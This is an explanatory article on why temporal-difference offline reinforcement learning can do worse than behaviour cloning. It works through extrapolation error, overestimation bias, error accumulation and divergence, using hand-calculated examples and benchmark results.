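# Why temporal-difference offline reinforcement learning can do worse than behaviour cloning on small or corrupted datasets

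## What do the two kinds of method learn from the same dataset?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Training adjusts how the agent picks actions to make the total reward as large as possible. In most of the field's well-known successes, the agent practised for millions of steps in a game or simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't try anything out. Training has to produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed record of what some person or program did. Hospitals and robotics laboratories hold such records and have good reasons not to let a half-trained program experiment.

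Behaviour cloning (BC) trains a policy to predict the action that followed each recorded state. Temporal-difference (TD) methods estimate how much future reward each action leads to and then favour the actions with high estimates. Because TD methods use the rewards, which BC ignores, they often outperform BC when the dataset contains poor decisions, but they can do worse when it is small or corrupted. They can also fail to beat BC on sound data of moderate size. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, trained two value-learning algorithms on records of people steering robot arms, and neither beat BC on any task.

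### The setting

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write as a tuple (S, A, T, d₀, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action, and d₀ the probability of each starting state. The function r assigns a reward to each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, so that earlier history adds nothing. The last item, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A run of the process from start to end is a trajectory, and its return is

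r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a dataset D of transitions (s, a, r, s′), each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the reward, and the next state. The behaviour policy that produced those actions may be one expert or a mixture of experts and beginners, and it is usually unknown. The learned policy still has to do well in the real environment, and to do better than the behaviour policy it has to act differently in some states. Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions that the data do not directly settle.

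### Two losses

BC is ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and actions as labels. In its usual form it minimises

BC loss = average over (s, a) in D of −log π(a | s)

which is smallest when the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. For a policy that outputs a single continuous action, such as a set of motor torques, the squared distance between π(s) and a does the same job. Two of the four recorded fields appear in this loss. Someone could delete every reward and every next state from the dataset and BC would produce exactly the same policy.

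TD methods learn a Q-function instead. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following some policy π afterwards. They minimise

TD loss = average over (s, a, r, s′) in D of ( Q(s, a) − ( r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) ) )²

All four fields appear here. The bracket that starts with r is the target for Q(s, a). It combines r, which comes from the dataset, with the model's current estimate of what the next state is worth. This use of the model's own estimate in its training target is called bootstrapping, and it is the most fundamental difference between the two methods. Unlike a BC label, which stays fixed however bad the policy is during training, a TD target changes whenever the Q-function does, and it is wrong if the Q-function is wrong at s′.

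Bootstrapping has a sound basis because a policy's true Q-function is the only function that exactly satisfies the equation "value now equals reward plus discounted value next". Levine and colleagues recall the classical result that any initial guess converges to the true values if you repeatedly replace it with the right side of this equation. That result assumes exact updates at every state and action, so the guarantee no longer holds with a neural network and a finite dataset. Practitioners add stabilisers, such as computing the target from a slightly out-of-date copy of the network. The copy makes the target change more slowly, but the target still depends on the model.

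The action π(s′) in the target is the one the policy being trained would take at s′, which may differ from the recorded action. In Q-learning, π(s′) is the action with the highest current Q-value. The target may therefore use the Q-function's estimate for an action that the dataset does not contain, and that estimate carries extrapolation error.

### From values to a policy

A Q-function does not act. Something has to turn it into a policy, and there are two main ways to do this.

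One way to get a policy from a Q-function is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. With only a few possible actions, this means comparing their Q-values. Continuous actions can't all be checked, so a second network, the actor, learns to output actions with high Q-values. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual offline version, which also limits how far the actor can stray from the behaviour policy.

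The other way is to go back to the recorded actions and copy them with unequal weights. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rule

weighted loss = average over (s, a) in D of −exp( A(s, a) / λ ) × log π(a | s)

where A(s, a), the advantage, is how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s. This is the BC loss with a multiplier. An action that the Q-function rates above average gets a large weight and an action below average a small one. The setting λ controls how much the values matter: as λ grows, every weight approaches 1 and the method turns back into BC. As it shrinks, the policy settles on the best-rated recorded action in each state. Weighting never needs a Q-value for an action outside the data at this step, which makes it the more cautious choice, though the Q-function behind the weights may still have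 used such values in its targets.

### Five transitions by hand

Suppose a robot crosses a building twice, collecting points on the way, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. On the first trip it takes the short corridor, picks up 4 points, reaches a junction, turns left and collects nothing more. On the second it takes the long corridor, passes through a detour, reaches the same junction, turns right and picks up 5 points.

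| | State | Action | Reward | Next state | BC: probability of this action | TD: final Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | short | 4 | Junction | 1/2 | 8.5 |
| 2 | Junction | left | 0 | end | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | Start | long | 0 | Detour | 1/2 | 4.05 |
| 4 | Detour | on | 0 | Junction | 1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Junction | right | 5 | end | 1/2 | 5 |

The first trip returns 4 and the second returns 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. The robot never took the best route, the short corridor and then right, which returns 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5.

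BC learns how often each action appears in each state. The data contain "short" and "long" once each at the start, and "left" and "right" once each at the junction, so the cloned policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability in both places. A quarter of the time it takes the route with a return of 8.5, and a quarter of the time it takes the long corridor and then turns left, for a return of 0. Its average return is about 4.14. BC ignores rewards, so the policy would be the same if the right turn gave 500 points instead of 5.

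TD starts with every Q-value at zero and updates all five entries at once in each sweep, using the best recorded action at the next state. After the first sweep, each entry equals its own reward: 4, 0, 0, 0, 5. In the second sweep, the junction's 5 raises entry 1 to 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 and entry 4 to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The third sweep raises entry 3 to 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, and after that nothing changes. Choosing the action with the highest Q-value gives "short" at the start and "right" at the junction, for a return of 8.5. Weighted copying with λ = 1 gives "short" a probability of about 0.99 and "right" a slightly higher one, for an average return of about 8.4.

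Two simpler methods miss this route. Copying only the better of the two trips gives a return of 4.05. Learning Q from the recorded returns without bootstrapping (the Monte Carlo approach) gives the same result, because it values "short" at 4 and "long" at 4.05 at the start, so the robot takes the long corridor. The short corridor's value is low because the only trip that used it ended badly for an unrelated reason. TD avoids this problem because its value for the junction depends on the best action recorded there, not on how that particular trip ended. However, 4.5 of TD's 8.5 comes from the model's own estimate at the junction, which nothing recorded on the first trip supports.

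Temporal-difference methods can combine parts of different trajectories, which is called stitching. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) describes it as combining a path from A to B with a path from B to C to get from A to C. Stitching is the main reason researchers accept the risks of bootstrapping. If the data already contain good complete trajectories, copying them may be enough. If the good parts are scattered across different trajectories, a method has to join them, and BC has no way to prefer one half of a trajectory to the other. *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications* (2022) does the joining before BC is trained. Its procedure, *Trajectory Stitching*, jumps from one trajectory to another where a plausible action would connect them and raise the expected return. It puts the joined trajectories into the dataset, and BC then copies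 the result. This still requires an estimate of value to decide which jumps raise the return, but the estimate is used while preparing the data.

In the robot example, TD benefits from both trips passing through exactly the same junction. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that trajectories almost never cross in realistic tasks. Values can then pass from one trajectory to another only if the network generalises by giving similar values to similar states, which other methods can do too. In their block-moving tests, Monte Carlo methods also joined experience from different trajectories. TD did slightly better, but the gap was much smaller than the one between small and large networks, and even TD failed in some tests where the joined route led through states absent from training. Their agents gathered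 their own data as they learned, so the result carries over to fixed datasets only with caution, but it weakens the claim that only TD can join trajectories. The five transitions show what bootstrapping guarantees when trajectories share a state, but in larger problems it is one of several ways to join them.

### The test suites

Most published comparisons of BC and TD methods use a few public collections of datasets, each with a simulator where researchers run the trained policy and score it.

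D4RL, from Fu and colleagues, has been the most common benchmark. Its locomotion tasks involve making simulated bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) run. Its datasets are named for the skill of the behaviour policy. For "medium" data, Fu and colleagues trained an agent online with soft actor-critic, a standard TD method, stopped it early and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. "Medium-replay" contains everything that agent did on the way to the medium level, including its clumsy first attempts. "Expert" data come from a well-trained policy, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts. Medium-replay is both more varied than medium and five to ten times smaller, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

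| Suite | Recorded behaviour | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | random, medium, medium-replay, medium-expert, expert | about 101,000 to 201,000 transitions for medium-replay, 1 to 2 million for the others | normalised; 100 is a soft actor-critic agent |
| D4RL Adroit (a 24-joint robot hand) | human; cloned (half human, half from a policy that imitates them); expert | 5,000 to 11,310 transitions for human, 500,000 to 1 million for the others | normalised; 100 is a clone that then improved by practice |
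| D4RL Kitchen (a robot arm among appliances) | human: complete, partial, mixed | 3,680 transitions for complete, 136,950 for each of the others | normalised; 100 is an estimate of the maximum |
| Robomimic (robot arms) | machine-generated, one skilled person, six people of varying skill | 200 demonstrations for one person, 300 for six | success rate |
| OGBench (mazes, manipulation, drawing) | noisy experts, short fragments, random exploration, undirected play | 85 datasets | success rate over five goals |

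D4RL's normalised score puts different tasks on one scale:

100 × (score − random policy's score) / (expert's score − random policy's score)

In the Hopper task, a random policy earns about −20 points and the reference expert earns 3,234. Fu and colleagues' BC policy, trained on medium data, earned 923.5, which becomes 29.0 on a scale where the random policy is 0 and the expert is 100. Scores can exceed 100, and BC scored 125.6 on the expert data for hammering a nail with the Adroit hand. The same score can mean different things in different domains, because each domain uses a different kind of "expert" as its reference.

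Robomimic, from Mandlekar and colleagues, measures success rates on tasks that range from lifting a cube to hanging a tool on a frame. The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested each policy in the simulator during training and reported its best success rate. Someone with only a fixed dataset could not use this method to choose when to stop training.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a suite built for agents that receive a goal as well as a state. Fixing one goal and rewriting the dataset's rewards to match it produces a standard offline reinforcement learning problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses the suite this way, taking ten environments, with five goals each, as its standard tasks.

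None of these datasets is corrupted as published. The weaker ones are suboptimal, meaning they accurately record poor behaviour. Researchers create corrupted data by altering the records in these same datasets, either with noise or as an adversary would.

OGBench also tests joining directly. Its "stitch" data for maze navigation consist of trajectories at most four cells long, and an agent may need to join up to eight of them. With a four-legged robot in the large maze, goal-conditioned BC reached the goal in 3% of attempts and a value method called GCIVL in 18%. HIQL, which learns its values the same way as GCIVL but extracts a two-level policy from them, reached it in 67%, so much of the benefit depended on how the policy was extracted. GCIVL did not always beat BC, even though its value function could in principle join trajectories. In the medium maze the two were level, with BC at 45%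 and GCIVL at 44%, and with a humanoid body in the medium maze BC led by 29% to 12%.

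## Why do value estimates go wrong on actions the dataset does not contain?

TD did well in the robot example partly because its target used only the best recorded action at each next state. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions, including those never tried there.

Suppose the detour has a side door that neither trip used. The door is locked, and a robot that tries it ends its trip with nothing. No transition in the dataset shows this, but a Q-network outputs a number for any state and action, so it outputs one for the door too. Say the number is 10. The update for transition 3 (start, long corridor, reward 0, detour) then goes like this:

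1. The highest Q-value at the detour is max(4.5, 10) = 10, for the door.
2. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.
3. Training moves the value of "long" at the start from 4.05 to 9.

"Short" is still worth 8.5, so the policy now takes the long corridor, tries the door and gets a return of 0. The cloned policy does better, with an average return of about 4.14. An engineer watching the training loss would not see the problem, because the Q-function fits all five recorded transitions exactly and the loss has no term for the door.

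BC never needs a value for the door. Because the action probabilities in a state sum to 1, raising the probability of "on" lowers the probability of the door. When a cloned policy or a TD policy runs, a small mistake can take it to a state unlike the recorded ones, where it may act badly. Unfamiliar actions also disturb TD training, but Levine and colleagues point out that unfamiliar states do not, because every s′ in a target comes from the dataset.

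The argument in its present form comes from two papers. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) reached a similar diagnosis in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* and focused on how the errors build up during training. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still describes the problem this way and credits both papers when it explains why offline learning is hard.

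### Three causes of extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the error to missing data, biased estimates of the transitions, and a loss that weights the data by the wrong distribution.

The estimated Q-value of a state-action pair missing from the dataset depends on how much similar data the network trained on and how it generalises from that data. The estimate can be arbitrarily bad when there is too little data near (s′, π(s′)), the next state and the action the policy chooses there.

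Biased transition estimates arise when the same action can lead to different next states. The true target averages over those states, but the dataset contains only the recorded outcomes. Suppose the short corridor is blocked half the time, a blocked trip earns nothing, and the corridor was open on the one recorded trip. Q-learning would still value "short" at 8.5, although its true value is 4.25. Only more recordings of the same action would help. Avoiding unseen actions would not, because this action is in the dataset.

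Poor weighting can distort value estimates even when the dataset contains every relevant state-action pair. Training usually samples transitions uniformly, so a pair that makes up one thousandth of the dataset gets about one thousandth of the weight in the loss. A network with limited capacity will fit the common pairs first. If the learned policy always takes the rare action, its estimated value depends on the part of the Q-function that was trained least. Giving rare pairs more weight could help, but it does nothing for pairs missing from the dataset. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) makes the same point in its analysis of the error.

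### The decision process that the batch implies

For problems small enough to store every Q-value in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues could say exactly what Q-learning does with a fixed dataset, or batch. It converges to the optimal values of a different decision process, which they construct from the batch in two steps:

- For a recorded pair (s, a), the probability of each next state is its observed frequency: the number of times s′ followed (s, a), divided by the number of times (s, a) occurs.
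- For an unrecorded pair, the process moves with certainty to an extra final state, and the reward for doing so is whatever Q-value the table held for that pair before training.

In this second process, the locked door really does give a return of 10 if its value started at 10. Q-learning correctly solves this process instead of the real one, so its results depend heavily on the starting values. If the table starts at zero and all rewards are positive, unseen actions have the lowest values and do no harm. If all rewards are negative, unseen actions have the highest values and Q-learning prefers them. The effect is harder to predict with a neural network, because the values of unseen state-action pairs shift each time training adjusts the shared weights to fit something else.

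The difference between a policy's true Q-value and its value in the batch's process is the extrapolation error, ε(s, a) = Q_true(s, a) − Q_batch(s, a). For a policy that picks one action π(s′) in each state, Fujimoto and colleagues' formula for it is

ε(s, a) = Σ over s′ of [ p_true(s′ | s, a) − p_batch(s′ | s, a) ] × ( r + γ Q_batch(s′, π(s′)) ) + γ × Σ over s′ of p_true(s′ | s, a) × ε(s′, π(s′))

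The first sum is the error introduced at this step. It is zero when the transition probabilities estimated from the batch are correct, and it grows with the value of the outcomes whose probabilities are wrong. The second sum is the discounted error at the next state and action, so the formula is recursive.

Suppose the robot follows the policy that heads for the door. At the detour, the true process gives 0 for the door and the batch's process gives 10, so ε = 0 − 10 = −10, where the negative sign means that the batch value is too high. At the start, the batch is right that the long corridor leads to the detour, so the first sum is zero. The second sum is 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so the entire error at the start comes from the next step. This matches the values above, where "long" has a true value of 0 under this policy and a learned value of 9.

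The recursion also shows when a value estimate is exact. In a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result, one recording of each state-action pair is enough to remove the error for any policy that takes only recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning restricted to recorded actions then does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the batch, provided the batch consists of complete trajectories. That is why the hand calculation in the robot example succeeded. The guarantee covers value tables in deterministic environments and does not carry over to a network that has to generalise between states.

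Generalising across states can produce a bad policy even from optimal data, as Fujimoto and colleagues show with an example in their appendix. The example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁, and the only reward is 1 for taking a₁ in s₀. The batch holds two transitions, both from the optimal policy: a₁ in s₀, which leads to s₁, and a₀ in s₁, which leads back. A cloned policy that stores one action per state copies this perfectly. Fujimoto and colleagues instead applied kernel-based reinforcement learning, which estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded uses of that action in similar states. Each action occurs only once in the batch, so it gets the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, that value is 5.26 for a₁ and 4.74 for a₀. The resulting policy therefore takes a₁ in s₁ as well, where it earns nothing, even though the values for the two recorded state-action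 pairs are exactly right.

### Why the errors come out too high

The target uses the maximum of the estimated action values, and the maximum of several noisy numbers is biased upwards. Errors that averaged out might do little damage, but these push the target too high, even if each estimate for an unseen action is as likely to be too low as too high.

Suppose the policy reaches a state with ten unseen actions, each truly worth 0, and the Q-network's estimate for each has an independent error drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The estimates are correct on average, but Q-learning uses the largest, which has an expected value of about 1.54. With γ = 0.9, the target for the preceding action is therefore about 1.39 too high on average. The expected maximum rises from about 0.56 with two unseen actions to about 2.51 with a hundred, so the bias grows with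 the number of unseen actions.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, used the same set-up to plot the bias against the number of actions. They also proved that it doesn't depend on the errors being normal or independent. If m actions have the same true value, and the errors sum to zero with an average square of C, the maximum exceeds the true value by at least √(C / (m − 1)). For ten actions with C = 1 that is a third. This is the most favourable case, and typical errors do worse.

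Overestimation does harm when it raises some values more than others, because it can then change the ranking of actions. It is uneven in offline learning because training fits the values of recorded actions to targets but not those of unseen actions, so unseen actions can more easily be overestimated enough to rank highest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as two separate difficulties. Maximisation favours optimistic errors in any Q-learning, online or offline, and in offline learning the selected action may also lie outside the data.

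The usual online remedy is Double Q-learning, which picks the action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another. In the ten-action example, with independent errors, the second estimate of the chosen action averages 0 and the bias disappears. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the common deep-learning version as only a partial remedy. Offline, both networks also train on the same transitions, which contain no evidence about unseen actions. If both generalise in the same wrong way, the second estimate will not correct the first.

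Q-networks probably make similar errors on actions outside the dataset. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) trained a Q-function for continuous actions using only recorded actions, both as inputs and in the targets, then searched for the action with the highest Q-value in each state. On Hopper medium data, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62, where 1 is the largest possible, while the actions with the highest Q-values averaged 0.95. For a robot hand manipulating a pen, the figures were 0.84 and 0.99. The paper's explanation is that a ReLU network, the standard type, extrapolates in a straight line beyond its training data. If the Q-value is rising at the edge of the recorded actions, it keeps rising until the action reaches its physical limit. Layer normalisation, which bounds how large the network's outputs can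 become, barely changed the average size of the chosen actions (0.94 and 0.99).

These figures show where the maximum lies but not how wrong the values there are, because a large action isn't necessarily a bad one. But unlike the ten independent errors above, the errors in a trained network follow a trend, so they don't average out over many actions or states.

### The Hopper experiment

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on the Hopper task. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic TD method that was then standard for continuous actions. In each test, one DDPG agent collected data by acting, and a second, freshly initialised DDPG agent learned from those data without acting.

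| Dataset | How they collected it | What happened to the agent that never acted |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything one agent did in 1 million training steps, with heavy random noise added for variety | Worse than the collecting agent; value estimates highly unstable |
| Concurrent | Both agents trained side by side on the same growing record of the first agent's actions | Worse in every trial; its values diverged while the collecting agent's stayed stable |
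| Expert | 1 million transitions from a fully trained agent | Failed to learn; it soon chose actions the expert would not take, and its values diverged rapidly |

The concurrent test is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and received the same data in the same order. They differed in their starting weights, and only one of them collected the data. When that agent overestimated an action, it tried the action, recorded the disappointing result, and lowered its estimate in the next updates. The other agent could not test its own overestimates. In online learning, overestimating untried actions can even help, because it leads the agent to explore them. With a fixed dataset, these overestimates stay uncorrected however long training lasts.

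The expert test is the most relevant to the comparison with BC. The data were nearly ideal for imitation, and BC did best of all the methods that Fujimoto and colleagues ran on them. DDPG had the same million transitions plus the rewards and learned nothing useful. Each result covers five random seeds. Other TD methods have failed in the same way, which suggests the problem is not specific to DDPG.

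### More data of the same kind

Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on expert data for HalfCheetah. The policy's actual returns were negative, while its Q-values were very large and positive. Overfitting to a small dataset does not seem to explain this failure, because overfitting should ease as the dataset grows, and the failure remained when they increased the number of expert transitions. The learning curves do resemble overfitting, since returns first improve and then collapse as training goes on.

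An expert takes a narrow range of actions in each state, so another hundred thousand expert transitions add more examples of those actions and almost none of any others. The Q-function's values for the actions the expert avoids are therefore still extrapolated from the actions it takes.

If that is right, data with wide coverage should be easier for TD even when the behaviour is poor. Kumar and colleagues found this with TD3, a TD method not adapted for offline use, which often did well on data from a uniformly random policy but could not handle data from a near-optimal one. Fujimoto and colleagues found something similar on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm. DDPG learned both from 5,000 steps of random behaviour, whereas a million expert transitions had not been enough in Hopper. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and random behaviour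 explores only simple environments well. In most locomotion tasks it never reaches the interesting states. Still, these results make the failures hard to explain by dataset size alone.

The problem also occurs with discrete actions, as in Atari games, where an agent chooses from a short list of joystick moves. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, recorded 10 million transitions from a single partly trained agent in each of nine games. Even the best of three standard Q-learning methods generally performed worse than the agent that had collected the data. Earlier that year, Agarwal and colleagues had reported that similar methods could match an online agent when they learned from its whole training history of 50 million steps. Those data were more varied because they came from many successive versions of the agent, but there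 were also five times as many of them. The contrast is therefore consistent with the coverage explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of coverage from that of dataset size.

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a proof and a simulation to argue that value estimates are less certain for unfamiliar next actions, which makes large errors more likely, and that choosing more familiar actions for the target makes the estimates more accurate.

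Dataset size can matter as well as coverage. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) tested Cal-QL, a TD method that deliberately lowers the values of poorly supported actions. Cal-QL learned poorly from 200,000 Hopper transitions but did significantly better with 1 million collected by the same policy. This need not contradict Kumar and colleagues, whose soft actor-critic agent did not lower these values. Once a method no longer relies on its value estimates for unseen actions, the remaining error is plausibly ordinary estimation error on the recorded ones, which shrinks with more data.

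Even methods built for offline use may fail with a very large dataset. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) trained four of them on datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions for four long, complex tasks, and every method failed completely on the hardest task. One of the four was a form of BC, which uses no Q-values, so unseen actions in the targets can't be the whole explanation. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, identifies another source of error. If the network cannot represent the bootstrapped target accurately, more data cannot remove the resulting bias, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task.

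## How does one wrong value spread through the rest of the value function?

Each TD target contains the value of the next state, so an error at one state enters the target of every recorded transition that leads there. In the robot example, the Q-network overvalued the door at the detour by 10 and, one step earlier, the long corridor by 9. A single error is multiplied by γ at each step back, so if the detour were ten steps from the start instead of one, the error at the start would be 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the error would be 9.0 after ten steps and 3.7 after a hundred.

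Overestimates spread more easily than underestimates, because an underestimate spreads only if it affects the action with the highest value. If the network had valued the door at −10, the highest value at the detour would still have been 4.5, and the start would have kept its correct value.

### The error recursion

A single error fades, but every round of training can add new ones. Kumar and colleagues track this build-up with two quantities. Let Q_k be the Q-function after round k of Q-learning and Q* the optimal Q-function. The total error ζ_k(s, a) is the absolute difference between Q_k(s, a) and Q*(s, a). The fitting error δ_k(s, a) is the absolute difference between Q_k(s, a) and the target computed from Q_{k−1}.

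The gap between Q_k and Q* has two parts, from Q_k to its target and from the target to Q*. The first part is the fitting error. In the second, the reward appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves γ times the difference between two maxima at the next state, one taken over Q_{k−1} and one over Q*. Two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference between their entries, so

ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ × average over s′ of [ max over a′ of ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′) ]

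Kumar and colleagues write the maximum over actions outside the average over next states, but it belongs inside because the worst action can differ from one next state to another. The maximum covers every action, including those missing from the dataset, and training never directly reduces the fitting error on those actions.

If the fitting error is at most δ everywhere, the bound on the total error is δ after one round, δ + γδ after two, and δ + γδ + γ²δ after three, plus a remainder from the starting values that shrinks to zero. The sum approaches δ / (1 − γ), which is 10δ for γ = 0.9, 100δ for γ = 0.99 and 1,000δ for γ = 0.999.

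The same growth happens with the ten unseen actions from the previous section. Each was truly worth 0, but the maximum of their noisy estimates averaged 1.54. If every state is like this and every backup (one update of a value from its target) adds the same upward error, the overestimate b settles where b = γ(b + 1.54), so b = 1.54γ / (1 − γ).

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess after 1 backup | 1.4 | 1.5 |
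| Excess after 10 backups | 9.0 | 14.6 |
| Excess in the long run | about 14 | about 152 |
| Highest possible true value, with rewards between 0 and 1 | 10 | 100 |

In both columns, the long-run excess is larger than any possible true value. An engineer who knows the range of the rewards can therefore recognise severe overestimation without running the policy, though estimates within the range of possible values may still be wrong.

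The excess can change the ranking of actions because it is uneven. It is largest where data are thin, and backups carry it into states that the data cover well. Kumar and colleagues mapped this on a small grid where the task was to go from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the behaviour policy headed for the bottom-right, with a little random exploration. Ordinary Q-learning carried large errors from the rarely visited squares into the frequently visited ones. Learning the value of the behaviour policy kept those errors from spreading, but the values were far from optimal because that policy was heading for the wrong corner.

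### From wrong values to lost return

Wrong values matter only through the actions they lead to. If every Q-value is within η of the truth, the action that looks best can be worse than the truly best one by up to 2η, because one value may be η too high and the other η too low. The policy can lose that much at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1 / (1 − γ), so the total loss is at most 2η / (1 − γ). Since η can be as large as δ / (1 − γ), the loss can reach 2δ / (1 − γ)². One factor of 1 / (1 − γ) comes from errors accumulating in the values, and the other from repeatedly acting on those values.

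With rewards between 0 and 1 and a fitting error of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 2 when γ = 0.9, where the maximum return is 10. When γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of 200, which is more than the maximum return of 100, so it guarantees nothing. Actual losses are usually much smaller, because the bound assumes that every error has the worst possible sign.

This argument needs a small fitting error everywhere, but training only keeps the error small on average over the dataset. Kumar and colleagues' theorem handles the difference. It covers Q-learning whose targets may use only policies from a chosen set Π. With the constant from the proof in their appendix, it reads

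loss ≤ [ 2γ / (1 − γ)² ] × C(Π) × (average fitting error) + α(Π) / (1 − γ)

The average is over the states in the dataset, using the allowed policy with the largest expected fitting error in each state. The concentrability coefficient C(Π) measures how much more often the allowed policies could visit a state than the dataset does. For each number of steps k, let c(k) be the smallest number such that the probability of reaching any state after k steps, under any sequence of allowed policies, is at most c(k) times that state's share of the dataset. C(Π) is the weighted average of the c(k), with weights (1 − γ)² k γ^(k−1).

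Suppose a junction makes up a thousandth of the dataset and the learned policy is there half the time at step k. Then c(k) is at least 500, and an error at the junction that hardly affected the training loss can matter 500 times as much as its share of the data suggests. If an allowed policy can reach a state that the dataset lacks, C(Π) is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The smallest possible C(Π) is 1, which Kumar and colleagues give for the case where one policy produced the data and Π contains only that policy.

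The last term, α(Π), measures the value lost by restricting the policy to Π. Adding policies to Π lowers α and raises C. Recording more transitions with the same behaviour policy can lower the fitting error on its usual actions, but it doesn't change C, which depends on proportions in the data rather than the amount. This fits the paper's finding that more expert data did not stop soft actor-critic from failing.

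### When values diverge

The recursion has a finite limit only if the fitting error stays bounded. With a neural network, the error may not stay bounded, because states share weights and an update at one state also changes the values of others. Values can grow without limit when three conditions hold: function approximation (a network or formula instead of a table), bootstrapping, and off-policy data (data whose mix of states and actions differs from what the evaluated policy would produce). Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the deadly triad in their standard textbook.

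A model with a single weight w is enough to show how an error spreads. Let the value of one state be w and the value of the next state 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. The dataset contains only the transition from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is 0.8w above its current value. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update raises w by 8%, because the target rises in proportion to w. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value.

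Removing any one of the three conditions stops the growth:

- With a table, the second state has its own entry, which stays fixed while the first settles at 0.9 times that value.
- With recorded returns as targets instead of bootstrapped ones, the target is 0 and w shrinks.
- If the data also contain the step that follows the second state, and that step ends the trip with nothing, its update lowers w by 40% and outweighs the 8% rise.

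An online agent would soon record that missing step. A fixed dataset never will.

A target network, the out-of-date copy that computes the targets, slows this growth. If the copy stays fixed for 1,000 updates at a time, w settles at 1.8 times the copy's weight before each refresh. Reaching roughly 2,100 times the starting value then takes 13 refreshes, or 13,000 updates instead of 100. The weight still diverges because the copy only delays the feedback, and the targets still depend on the network's own estimates.

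### Long horizons and late rewards

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that. After the first round of fitting, only the last action before the goal has the right value. Each later round moves that information one step back, so a state 500 steps from the goal needs 500 rounds, each with its own fitting error. If there are rewards along the way, much of each target comes from the dataset instead of from earlier estimates.

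The network also has to learn small differences in value. With γ = 0.99, a state 500 steps from the goal is worth 0.0066, and wasting one step lowers that by 0.00007. Increasing γ to 0.999 raises the value to 0.61 and the difference to 0.0006, but raises the limit on accumulated error from 100δ to 1,000δ.

Errors accumulate less when the chain of backups is shorter. *n*-step returns shorten it by summing *n* recorded rewards before bootstrapping. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) uses a simple model in which each of D chained backups adds an error of at most ε, for a total of at most Dε. For a 1,000-step task, the bound is 1,000ε with ordinary TD and 40ε with 25-step returns, if the longer backups are equally accurate. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that, with discounting, valuing blocks of h actions at once changes the accumulation factor from 1 / (1 − γ) to 1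 / (1 − γ^h). With γ = 0.99 and blocks of ten, it falls from 100 to about 10.5. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) generates the extra steps with a learned model of the environment, and finds that longer rollouts exponentially reduce the weight of the final bootstrapped value, which tends to be too high.

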